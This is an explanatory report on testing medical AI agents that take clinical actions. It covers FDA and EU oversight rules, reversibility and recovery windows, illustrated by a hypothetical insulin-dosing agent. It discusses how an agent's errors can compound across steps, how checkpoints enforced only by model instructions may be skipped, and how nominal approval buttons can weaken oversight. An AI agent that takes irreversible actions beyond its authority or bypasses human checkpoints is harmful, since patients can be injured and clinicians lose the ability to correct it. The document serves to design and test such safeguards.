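# Acceptance criteria for medical AI that takes actions: reversibility, scope of authority, confirmation, halting and rollback

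## Medical software that takes actions, and what an acceptance criterion is

An action-taking device is a medical device whose software carries out a clinical step itself, with or without a clinician's supervision. Most medical software only informs clinicians. It might estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or mark a suspicious patch on a scan, and a clinician then decides what to do. An action-taking device changes the dose, writes the order, renews the prescription or drives the pump. Before such a device treats patients, its maker has to decide what it must get right in testing, and how reliably. Engineers call such a threshold an acceptance criterion.

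Action-taking devices vary widely in how much they can do. The software in the MiniMed 630G insulin pump can suspend delivery for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reads below a preset threshold, according to *MiniMed 630G System*, a copy of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data published by the consultancy Innolitics. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes that computes insulin instructions from a clinician's treatment plan and leaves the patient to follow them. UpDoc's maker also advertises a platform of AI agents that connect to a clinic's electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patient data and through which clinicians write orders. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes this description to the company. An agent with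 permission to write in the record could order tests and prescribe drugs, which is much broader authority than suspending insulin delivery.

The difference between informing and acting is one of degree. A risk score leaves open what to do next, while a message telling a patient to go to the emergency department comes close to making that decision for him. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA allows for such a continuum in an August 2026 discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor policy.

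When medical software informs, somebody usually has a chance to notice an error before it reaches the patient, but software that acts can remove that chance. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, draws a sharper contrast between a wrong figure, which a right one can later contradict, and an executed action, which has already happened. The difference is a little less clear in medicine, because a nurse may act on a wrong figure within minutes, and a clinic can cancel many orders before anybody draws blood.

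### How an AI agent carries out a step

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan several steps and carry them out by calling other software. A hypothetical agent manages the care of adults with type 2 diabetes between clinic visits. Its patients inject basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that holds blood glucose steady overnight and between meals. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes harm mostly over years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that can lead to confusion, seizures or death within hours. The agent can take four actions.

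| Action | What carries it out | A wrong version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Message the patient | The clinic's phone app | Tells a patient with low readings to carry on as usual |
| Order a blood test | Laboratory ordering in the EHR | Orders the test for another patient of the same name |
| Change the basal insulin dose | The medication list in the EHR, which feeds the dose shown in the app | Raises the dose because of a faulty glucose reading |
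| Send a prescription to a pharmacy | The electronic prescribing service | Prescribes a fast-acting mealtime insulin in place of the basal one |

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of basal insulin a night and her morning glucose has been above her doctor's target all week. The model inside the agent produces only text. A program around it supplies the goal, the patient's data and a list of tools, which are operations the model may request, each with a name and blanks to fill in. The model writes a request to set this patient's basal dose to 22 units from tonight. Nothing outside the agent changes until a software interface to the EHR receives the request, checks that the form is complete and that the agent's account has permission, and writes the new dose into the medication list. The EHR returns a confirmation or an error message, which the program adds to the model's input. The model then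 writes its next request, perhaps to send the patient a message about the new dose. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches its step limit.

Different pieces of software propose an action and execute it, so a designer can put a check between the two steps. *Never the Number* bases a rule on this separation: a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. The rule comes from a system that returned figures, and its extension to actions is an argument by analogy that no trial supports. But the architecture it relies on is ordinary, and most safeguards for agents also sit between proposal and execution.

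The loop also lets an error in one step carry into the next. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, points out that a tool that answers a single question fails once, whereas an agent may execute dozens of interdependent actions before any human review. It lists tool misuse as a separate failure category, in which the agent picks the wrong tool, fills in the request badly or misreads the result. If the insulin agent starts by fetching a different patient's glucose readings, the dose change, the message and the prescription will all be wrong. Because they agree with one another, a clinician who glances over the record may not notice the error.

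### The action surface

The action surface of a device is every action it is technically able to take, along with the systems and patients those actions can affect. For the insulin agent, that means the four actions in the table, for every patient whose record it can open. If the clinic's IT department gives the agent a login with a nurse practitioner's full permissions, its action surface also includes stopping a blood thinner, whether or not anyone intended that.

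The same model can therefore be harmless in one device and dangerous in another. If it has read-only access to the record, the worst it can do is display a bad sentence on a screen, but if it can use the prescribing service, the same mistaken reasoning sends a drug to a pharmacy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades an agent's impact partly by the range of actions it can take and how much each action can change. It also separates agents that affect the outside world only through people from agents that act on physical objects directly. By that measure, the insulin agent has less direct reach than a pump, since its patients still inject the insulin themselves and may balk at a strange dose.

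A filter can look for harmful text because the harm lies in the words. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that the harm in an action depends instead on how the authority it exercises compares with the authority the user granted, which the text of the request does not show. "Basal dose, 22 units" is routine if the patient's doctor has let the agent adjust up to 30 units, but a breach if the doctor has reserved dose changes for herself. This position paper covers agents in general, and its account needs an addition in medicine, because a dose well inside the granted range can still harm a patient who has stopped eating. The action must be both authorized and clinically appropriate, and no one can judge either from the model's output alone.

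The best historical evidence that the harm from a software error depends on the surrounding machine comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. A related machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that played a part in the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but it also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that limited the consequences of the error. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the manufacturer relied more on software for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of the existing interlocks. The shared error did far more damage in the Therac-25, which had fewer physical safeguards. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which the software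 runs, not of the software itself. They also warn against blaming a single cause, and the Therac software was ordinary hand-written code, so the case is not evidence of how often an AI model errs.

The action surface is useful to a tester because it is short. Nobody can list everything a patient might type to the insulin agent. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that, for generative AI devices in general, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample. But a tester can list the agent's four actions, with the drugs and dose ranges that each will accept. The message in the first row of the table is free text, so an agent that cannot write more than 30 units into the record could still tell a patient to inject 60. The list also has to include what a message can make a patient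 do.

### What an acceptance criterion is

An acceptance criterion is a threshold that the manufacturer fixes before testing and that the device must meet to pass. Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, states in the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that the standard expectation is for manufacturers to derive predetermined acceptance criteria from the design inputs, the written requirements for what the device has to do. The criteria are set in advance because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can make almost any result pass. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, places the choice of criteria, thresholds and statistical methods in the planning step because these choices can affect how the manufacturer collects and uses data.

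Many of the requirements come from risk analysis. The international standard for this, ISO 14971, treats risk as a combination of the severity of a harm and its probability. The manufacturer lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates the severity and probability of each, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the insulin agent, one hazard is a dose increase based on a faulty reading. The harm is severe hypoglycaemia, so the manufacturer can tolerate only a very low probability. A possible control is a cap on how far the agent may raise the dose in a week. The cap becomes a design input, and the acceptance criterion might be that the agent never exceeds it in a set number of simulated patient-weeks, some with faulty readings planted in the data.

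A real set of criteria exists close to this example. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers glucose sensors that can send their readings to other devices, including systems that dose insulin automatically. The order begins with a table of risks, among them treatment decisions that rest on falsely high or falsely low values. It then sets numerical requirements, and a sensor that misses them falls outside the classification and, by default, into the FDA's strictest device class. In a clinical study in adults, the share of sensor readings close to a laboratory blood glucose value must clear these floors (glucose is in milligrams per decilitre, mg/dL):

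| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL (below 70) or 15% (other ranges) | Within 40 mg/dL (below 70) or 40% (other ranges) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% | More than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% | More than 99% |

An observed share just above the floor is not enough, because the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound on that share must exceed the floor as well. This bound is a cautious estimate that allows for luck in a small sample. If 180 out of 200 low readings fall within 15 mg/dL, the observed share is 90 percent and the bound is about 86 percent, so the sensor passes that line. If 45 out of 50 do, the share is again 90 percent, but the bound drops to about 81 percent and the sensor fails. (Both sums treat the readings as independent.)

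Two further rules allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads above 180, no matching blood value may be below 70, and when it reads below 70, none may be above 180. The first error could lead a dosing system to give insulin to a patient who is already hypoglycaemic. A single violation of either rule in the study fails the sensor, however good its average. These rules apply the logic of ISO 14971 numerically, by setting the strictest limits on the errors most likely to do serious harm. The thresholds do not transfer to an AI agent, because a sensor measures and takes no clinical action, but criteria for an agent can take the same form.

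An acceptance criterion differs from a benchmark score. A benchmark is a reusable test that scores a device's performance at one point in time. A score of 92 on a set of medical questions is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a pass threshold and can justify it. Once a manufacturer has done so in advance, the benchmark can serve as the test for a criterion. A general claim of accuracy is weaker still, because it averages over errors of very different severity. If the insulin agent gets 99 percent of 1,000 dose changes right, the ten wrong doses could all be one unit too low or all be ten times too high.

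A zero-error criterion is easiest to defend when the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. UpDoc's plan for later software changes, which the FDA authorised along with the app, requires a 100 percent pass rate in automated tests, an exact match between imported and manually entered data, and no incorrect unit conversions. It also requires every change to keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic. An agent whose model may produce different requests from the same data needs repeated trials, and a test run without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for deterministic software.

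No regulator has yet set binding criteria of this kind for generative AI devices. Lenz objects that the FDA's discussion paper does not address how developers should write design inputs for these devices, a question she thinks arguably should have come before any discussion of how to assess them. Her objection is fair. "Gives safe advice" is a poor design input because nobody can say exactly when a device has met it. Requirements about actions can often be as definite as "never raises the basal dose above the clinician's limit," which is a good design input.

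Four properties of a device's actions are suited to such requirements. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state after an action, and how long they have to do it. Scope of authority is the set of actions, patients, drugs and doses for which the device has permission, which may be much smaller than its action surface. Independent confirmation is approval of a step by a person or system that does not share the device's data, reasoning or likely errors. It matters most for steps that nobody can undo. Halting and rollback concern whether someone can stop a sequence of linked actions midway and return the records and the patient, as far as possible, to their state before the sequence began.

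## How regulators rate software that acts

The FDA has put up for discussion a scheme that rates the risk of generative AI devices by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scheme appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The paper's definition of generative AI, as quoted by Eglovitch, covers models that produce new text, images or other content by imitating the structure of their input data.

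### Status of the discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy, so it is not binding. The FDA says on its web page that the paper sets no expectations for the evidence in a manufacturer's application. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses, and specialists disagree. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit existing processes, while those about monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach as a whole would almost certainly require new legislation from Congress.

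Formal guidance may take years. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance documents came years later, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. In the meantime, the agency made policy one device at a time. In 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, it accepted the first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed kinds of software changes without a new application.

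The FDA's individual decisions are therefore the best guide for now to what it will accept, and there are very few. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, the insulin app UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may disagree because they define the use of generative AI differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so no generative model chooses the treatment.

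Innolitics also gives one of the fullest accounts of the discussion paper, which has 30 pages and 26 questions. It sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers and campaigned for some of the ideas the FDA is now considering, so its opinions of the paper deserve more caution than its descriptions.

### The two axes

The first axis, the activity a software function performs, has four levels. The insulin agent from the previous section could be at any of them, depending on how its maker sets it up.

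| Step on the activity axis | What the insulin agent would do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the patient's average morning glucose | Anyone who chooses to |
| Action-directing information | Tell the patient to inject 22 units tonight | The patient, as told |
| Action-taking with clinician supervision | Write the 22-unit dose into the record while a doctor oversees it | The agent, with a clinician |
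| Fully autonomous action | Write the 22-unit dose with no clinician involved | The agent alone |

The second axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, which runs from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so a fully autonomous function with severe consequences has the highest rating. The law firm WSGR points out that a function that takes actions does not automatically receive this rating, because the rating also depends on the consequences of a wrong action.

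The FDA's examples show how the axes work together. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash rates low, according to Innolitics. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust basal insulin rates high, although the software only gives information in both cases. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting a thrombolytic order set for a stroke. A thrombolytic dissolves blood clots, and an order set is a bundle of linked orders that a clinician normally launches together. The drug can save brain tissue when a clot has blocked an artery, but it can kill the patient if the stroke comes from a bleed.

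Both functions are fully autonomous, so their difference in rank has to come from the second axis. But they also differ in other ways. The word "confirmed" means that a test has already settled the diagnosis, which makes an error less likely but no less serious. The treatments also differ in how much time a doctor has to stop them. A course of antibiotics often lasts about ten days, and a doctor who spots the mistake on the first evening can cancel most of it. A thrombolytic enters the blood within minutes or, with some drugs, over about an hour. The ranking is sensible, but the example doesn't show how much of it comes from the severity of the harm and how much from the time available to prevent it.

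Several details can change a function's position on the grid. WSGR mentions software that only measures something, so it directs nobody, but whose users cannot check the measurement. The same output may carry more risk when it goes to a patient than to a professional, or to a generalist than to a specialist. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive message less directive. A conversation that begins with general information can turn into instructions after a few exchanges, so the FDA is considering the risk of chat functions across whole, realistic conversations.

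The supervised step is the hardest to place. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as acting under continuous clinician supervision. A doctor who approves every dose before it takes effect clearly supervises the insulin agent. A doctor who skims a list of the week's changes every Friday might say she supervises it too, but by then the patient has injected the new dose several times. If supervision must be continuous, her agent belongs on the fully autonomous step.

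Manufacturers cannot yet tell from a device's place on the grid what they need to do. The FDA suggests that riskier devices could need more testing, but Covington notes that the paper does not describe what scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would face. The paper also does not connect the grid to the three classes, from low to high risk, into which US law already sorts medical devices. In its press release, the FDA calls the grid a possible framework that might inform regulatory expectations.

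### Irreversible actions in the proposed tests

The paper mentions irreversibility when it discusses testing. The FDA is considering two kinds of evidence before sale. Benchmarking would put the device through many non-clinical tests, and clinical confirmation would then check that it performs in real or realistic use.

Innolitics lists ten benchmarking elements, nine of which concern qualities that any generative AI device might need, such as recognising an emergency or computing a dose from body weight. The tenth, A.1, applies only to devices that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It covers the skills they need to do this, called agentic competencies. As Innolitics summarises the appendix, A.1 would test whether the device plans within its safety limits, recognises errors from its tools and has human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

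For the insulin agent, the first two are fairly easy to test. A tester can set a limit of 30 units and see whether the agent ever plans to exceed it. She can also make the EHR return an error and see whether the agent tells the patient that the dose has changed when it has not. The checkpoint is harder to test because somebody first has to decide which actions are irreversible, and an action's reversibility can change over time. At noon, a clinic can cancel tonight's dose change in seconds. Once the patient injects the insulin at bedtime, nobody can remove it, and clinicians can only offset it with sugar or other treatment.

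A checkpoint's reliability also depends on what enforces it. A developer can instruct the model to ask for approval before it sends a prescription, but the model may occasionally fail to ask. If the developer instead makes the prescribing service reject any request that lacks a clinician's approval, that failure has no effect. Benchmarking the model alone would miss this difference. The FDA proposes benchmarking "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed," as quoted by Innolitics, which would include the prescribing service's check.

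Shadow deployment, one of the approaches under consideration for clinical confirmation, has a weakness peculiar to devices that take actions. The device runs on live data while its outputs are recorded but do not affect care. Suppose the insulin agent proposes raising a patient's dose from 20 to 22 units. The patient keeps injecting 20, so her glucose the next morning reflects the old dose, and the agent's second proposal responds to a patient who never received its first. Shadow deployment can therefore show how good the agent's first proposals are, but it is poor evidence about later steps, which depend on earlier ones. It also gives nobody a chance to practise stopping a sequence that has already changed something.

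According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA separately asks whether software needs extra evaluation or oversight when it takes multiple steps autonomously, uses external tools or leaves fewer opportunities for human review. The agency proposes no distinct framework for agents. Some agentic systems may fall outside device regulation altogether, and Innolitics gives documentation and outreach agents as likely examples. That boundary could cause problems. A program that only books follow-up calls may not be a medical device, but if it fails to book the call after the insulin agent raises a dose, nobody asks the patient about her low readings.

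### Whether independence and severity are enough

The case for measuring anything beyond the two axes can be set out in four steps:

1. The grid places a function by the independence of its activity and the consequence of a wrong output.
2. Two devices can match on both and still differ in how many of their errors someone, or something, catches and undoes before a patient comes to harm.
3. Undoing errors in time lowers the risk.
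4. So devices at the same point on the grid can differ in risk, and a safety test has to measure something more.

The first step is true, with the qualification that a function's position on the grid already partly reflects the chance of catching an error, since it depends on details such as whether the user can check an output. A defender of the grid could add that the FDA never claimed it was complete. WSGR calls it a heuristic that by design sets neither a device's legal class nor its evidence requirements, and the FDA has asked the public how useful it is. This is a fair defence of the grid as a way of sorting devices. It is less help to a manufacturer if a device's position on the grid will decide how much testing it gets, because the manufacturer still needs to know what to test.

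Two hypothetical insulin agents that act without a clinician illustrate the second step. Each receives a faulty glucose reading and doubles a patient's dose from 20 to 40 units. The first agent makes the change at 9.55 pm, and the patient injects at 10 pm. The second makes its changes in the morning, and a separate program compares each change with the day's later readings and restores the old dose if the readings do not support the new one. Injecting 40 units does the same harm in either case. If, for illustration, each agent makes 10 wrong changes in every 10,000 and the checking program undoes 8 of the second agent's 10, patients inject 10 wrong doses under the first agent and 2 under the second.

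If the manufacturer built the checking program, the second device can reasonably be treated as simply more accurate, because its real output is the dose still in place at bedtime. The tester still has to test the checking program, including how long it needs and what happens on days with no later readings. But if a hospital pharmacist catches the errors, the hospital provides the protection, and the identical device is more dangerous in a clinic that has no pharmacist.

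The third step needs a condition too, because a program that cancels wrong changes will also cancel some right ones, and a patient who needed more insulin then goes without it. Undoing errors lowers the overall risk only if it prevents more harm than false cancellations cause. That is likely with basal insulin, since one night of high glucose is usually much less dangerous than a large overdose. But when a stroke patient needs a thrombolytic, a false cancellation could leave her unable to use an arm.

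The most serious objection is that severity already includes recoverability. A reviewer rates a wrongly given thrombolytic as severe partly because nobody can reverse a large brain bleed. If she then marks the action down for being irreversible, she counts the same fact twice, and devices that take grave but well-controlled actions will seem riskier than they are.

The reply depends on separating the harm from the action that leads to it. Severity describes the injury, including whether it is permanent. Recoverability describes the period before the injury, when somebody may still be able to prevent it, and depends on timing and system design. The recovery window is the time between an action and the point after which its harm can no longer be prevented. The two insulin agents threaten the same injury, but only one leaves most of a day to prevent it. A chemotherapy order with a tenfold overdose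 could kill a patient, but if the infusion is a week away, a pharmacist has a week to find the mistake. Because a severe harm can come with either a short or a long recovery window, a severity rating does not show how long the window is.

The objection holds for some actions. Once a patient with a bleeding stroke has received a full dose of thrombolytic, little time is left and no design feature can remove the drug. Rating this action as unrecoverable as well as severe adds almost nothing to its rank. But the double counting comes from adding the two ratings into a single score. A manufacturer can instead leave the severity rating as it is and use the recovery window to decide what to test. For the chemotherapy order, it would test whether a cancellation reaches the pharmacy in time, and for the thrombolytic, whether the device can ever start the drug without approval.

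The first axis of the FDA's grid records how much a clinician is involved, which is only a rough substitute for the probability of harm because it leaves out recoverability. Lenz likens the two axes to probability and severity, the two parts of risk in ISO 14971. As a device becomes more independent, oversight falls and harm from an incorrect output becomes more probable. A full ISO 14971 analysis would also count recoverability under probability, since catching errors in time makes harm less probable. Clinician involvement doesn't show whether an error can be caught in time. A doctor may watch a thrombolytic go in and be unable to take it back. When a device renews a prescription for a cholesterol drug, nobody may be watching, but the patient has a month's supply at home and the clinic has weeks to cancel. Judged by independence alone, the supervised thrombolytic looks safer than the unsupervised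 renewal.

How much this matters depends on how often real devices take actions that have some of these properties (severe, quick, irreversible) but not others. If nearly every severe action were also quick and irreversible, the grid would rank devices about as well as a longer list of measures. The examples here cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show that a manufacturer cannot assume the properties occur together. The FDA's agentic element supports this, because a checkpoint before irreversible actions only makes sense if the tester has already asked which of the device's actions are irreversible.

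### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 comments had come in by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, published its article *GenAI*, which found that the advice varied widely. Commenters included patients, care providers and medical technology firms, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

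The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) discusses the grid at length. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and employers, so it has an interest in both light regulation and clear rules. It supports the grid's two axes and calls them a meaningful advance for a field that ranges from information tools to systems that can initiate clinical orders. Its main complaint is that manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on the grid, so it asks for objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine.

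The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device leads to a very different regulatory burden. Manufacturers may then design around the boundary and neglect the actual risk. For example, a company could move its device from the autonomous step to the supervised one by adding an approval button that a busy clinician presses two hundred times a day, even if this catches hardly any more errors. A criterion that counted how many planted errors clinicians stop would be harder to satisfy in this way.

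The Chamber's most relevant proposal is that the second axis, consequences, should reflect the actual pathway from an output to a clinical action, including any human reviewer, the reviewer's qualifications and the urgency of the case. This would bring much of recoverability into the grid, because a qualified reviewer with plenty of time has more chances to catch an error. But the activity axis already gives a device credit for clinician supervision, so lowering the consequences rating for the same reviewer would count that supervision twice. The earlier objection to a separate measure of recoverability was also about double counting. Measuring the pathway on its own would avoid the double counting.

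The Chamber prefers evaluations of specific tasks under defined conditions over broad claims of competency. This works well for devices that take actions, because manufacturers can often state exact requirements for those actions. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence.

Another dispute is over how much evidence should come before sale and how much after. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. It reasons that a study before sale covers one version of the software in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make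 them in practice.

Innolitics has a good case for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward when software only informs, but for software that acts, the merits of that trade depend on how much time there is to undo an action. Reviewing a sample of last week's actions can reveal a fault in how the insulin agent words its messages, and the clinic can correct it with little harm done. If the fault is in how a device starts thrombolytics, the first evidence may be a patient's death. The less time there is to undo an action, the more of the evidence must be gathered before the device is released.

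The FDA appears to have taken no further public action on the paper since the comments closed. Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news site STAT in August that the goal is "formal policy guidance," according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. He expects both broad guidance on generative AI and narrower documents on difficult topics. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would settle which AI products the FDA oversees and let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

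### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, sets a design requirement instead of rating software on a grid. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, and an agent that sets insulin doses would normally need such an assessment. The duty will not apply to AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2027.

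Under the Article, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Autonomy and risk are therefore part of the EU's rule too, but they determine how strong the oversight must be. The ability to reverse outputs and stop the system is a separate requirement.

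Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to reverse a system's output and halt it in a safe state, but both are hard to define in medicine. Reversing an output may only delete a line from the medication list, which does nothing for a patient who has already injected the dose. What counts as a safe state depends on the treatment. An insulin agent that stops can usually leave the last doctor-approved dose in place overnight, but a device that controls a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient by switching off. Article 14 sets no time limit for halting and no pass mark for oversight, so manufacturers have to set those thresholds for each device.

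The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check is meant to keep the authorities from stopping or detaining the wrong person because of a false match. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control where legislators consider the rule disproportionate. Article 14 imposes no such rule on medical devices, even those that could give an irreversible treatment. Adding a second check would not guarantee two independent judgments, because two clinicians who rely on the same wrong weight in a patient's record can both approve the wrong dose.

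## Reversibility of clinical actions

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to reverse a device's output. To test this, a manufacturer first has to specify what must return to its earlier state, and by when.

An action is reversible if somebody can fully restore the earlier state within a specified time. If the insulin agent orders a blood test for next week, a nurse can delete the order today with no effect on the patient. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can fully or partly offset its effect. For example, a patient who has injected too much insulin can eat sugar to raise her blood glucose, although the insulin stays in her body. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect on the patient or adequately offset it, as with the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25.

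Whether an action is compensable or irreversible depends on what "adequately" means, so the manufacturer has to define the word before testing. For the insulin agent, it could use the definition of severe hypoglycaemia from drug trials. In the trials on the FDA label for Lantus, a brand of the long-acting insulin glargine, this meant symptoms that required another person's help, along with either very low blood glucose (below 50 mg/dL in most of the trials) or prompt recovery after treatment. An overdose is compensable if extra glucose reliably keeps patients out of that state. If the glucose often comes too late, the manufacturer should treat the overdose as irreversible, even though most patients would survive.

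### Restoring the record and restoring the patient

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint about software agents in general, sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full copy of the earlier state must exist. Whoever restores it must already have permission to do so without anyone else's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the insulin agent changes a dose from 20 to 40 units, the EHR keeps the old dose in its history, and the agent's account can write it back. But once the patient has read the new dose in her app and injected it, she has acted on the change, and exact restoration is no longer possible.

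*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes are reversible. Medicine needs to divide the outside world further into the record and the patient. After a mistaken 40-unit dose is given, deleting the agent's faulty reasoning does not correct the record, and the drug remains in the patient even after the record is corrected.

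*Revisable by Design* also leaves elapsed time out of its account of an agent's state, on the grounds that time already spent doesn't affect what to roll back. That may work for files, but after an insulin dose, what anyone can still do depends largely on how many hours have passed.

A restored record can mislead a doctor. If the clinic changes the medication list back to 20 units at midnight, a doctor in the emergency department at 3 am sees an ordinary dose and has one less reason to suspect an overdose. The correction should keep the wrong dose visible and show the hours when the patient could have followed it.

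Restoring everything to an earlier state can also erase correct changes made since then. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased someone else's later edit in all eight cases. In a clinic, the lost edit might be a drug allergy that a nurse entered an hour after the agent's mistake.

### The recovery condition

People can prevent the harm from a wrong action if they finish correcting it before the recovery window closes:

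time to detect + time to decide + time to correct < recovery window

Time to detect runs from the action until a person or program recognises the mistake. It depends partly on the manufacturer's automatic checks and alerts, and partly on how often clinic staff review the system's actions. A wrong dose can take a long time to detect because "40 units" looks as ordinary as "20 units". The review by Revesai and Mushiri reports that numerical errors, such as miscalculated doses, had the lowest detection rates relative to their clinical severity.

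Time to decide is the time between someone noticing an error and a person with the authority to correct it choosing a correction. It depends mostly on the clinic's staffing. A nurse who notices a wrong dose at 8 pm may spend an hour finding the doctor on call, unless the clinic has agreed in advance that any nurse may restore the last approved dose.

Time to correct is measured until the correction takes effect where it matters. The clinic only partly controls how long that takes, because it also depends on the pharmacy, the company that runs the app, and the patient. Entering the corrected dose of 20 units in the EHR takes seconds, but the correction is complete only when the patient knows about it.

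The recovery window depends on the drug, the patient's body and the treatment schedule. A designer cannot change how fast a given insulin acts, but can choose what time of day the agent acts. The window also depends on the remedy. Cancelling the dose works only until the injection, whereas giving glucose can work for some time afterwards. A manufacturer that states a recovery window therefore has to say which remedy it applies to.

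The condition must hold in each case, so averages can mislead. Suppose the insulin agent changes doses evenly around the clock, patients inject at 10 pm, and a pharmacist reviews all changes at 4 pm and catches every error. Deciding takes an hour and the correction takes another 15 minutes to reach the patient, so the patient has the right dose by 5.15 pm. On average, an error waits 12 hours for the review and is fixed after 13 hours 15 minutes, but the next injection comes only 12 hours after the change. By these averages the clinic fails, yet it prevents three quarters of the wrong injections. It misses only the errors made between 4 pm and 10 pm, because the patient injects before the next review.

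The share of missed errors can be reduced without a better AI model. It drops from 25 percent to about 8 percent if the pharmacist moves the review to 8 pm, and to zero if the manufacturer bars the agent from changing doses between 4 pm and 10 pm.

### A doubled dose, hour by hour

Suppose the record of a patient who weighs 100 kilograms stores her basal dose as a volume, 0.2 millilitres. Her insulin glargine contains 100 units per millilitre, so she takes 20 units. The agent wrongly uses 200 units per millilitre, the strength of a different product, and calculates a dose of 40 units. Because she is running out of insulin, the agent also prepares a prescription with the new dose. The clinic's system holds all prescriptions and dose changes for half an hour before releasing them.

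| Tuesday | What has happened | What people can still do | Class at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 am | The agent has written the order, which is on hold in the EHR | Withdraw it | Reversible |
| 9.30 am | The pharmacy has the prescription and the app shows 40 units | Cancel before the pharmacist dispenses, and correct the app | Reversible, with the pharmacy's help |
| 2.00 pm | The patient has the insulin, with 40 units on the box | Reach her before she injects | Reversible, if she gets the message |
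| 10.00 pm | She injects 40 units | Give glucose and keep checking her | Compensable |
| Overnight | Severe hypoglycaemia injures her brain | Limit further damage | Irreversible |

Until the injection, the action stays in the same reversibility class but becomes harder to correct. At 9.15 am, one click is enough. At 3 pm, the clinic can still correct the app in seconds, but somebody also has to speak to her because the box in her kitchen is still marked 40 units.

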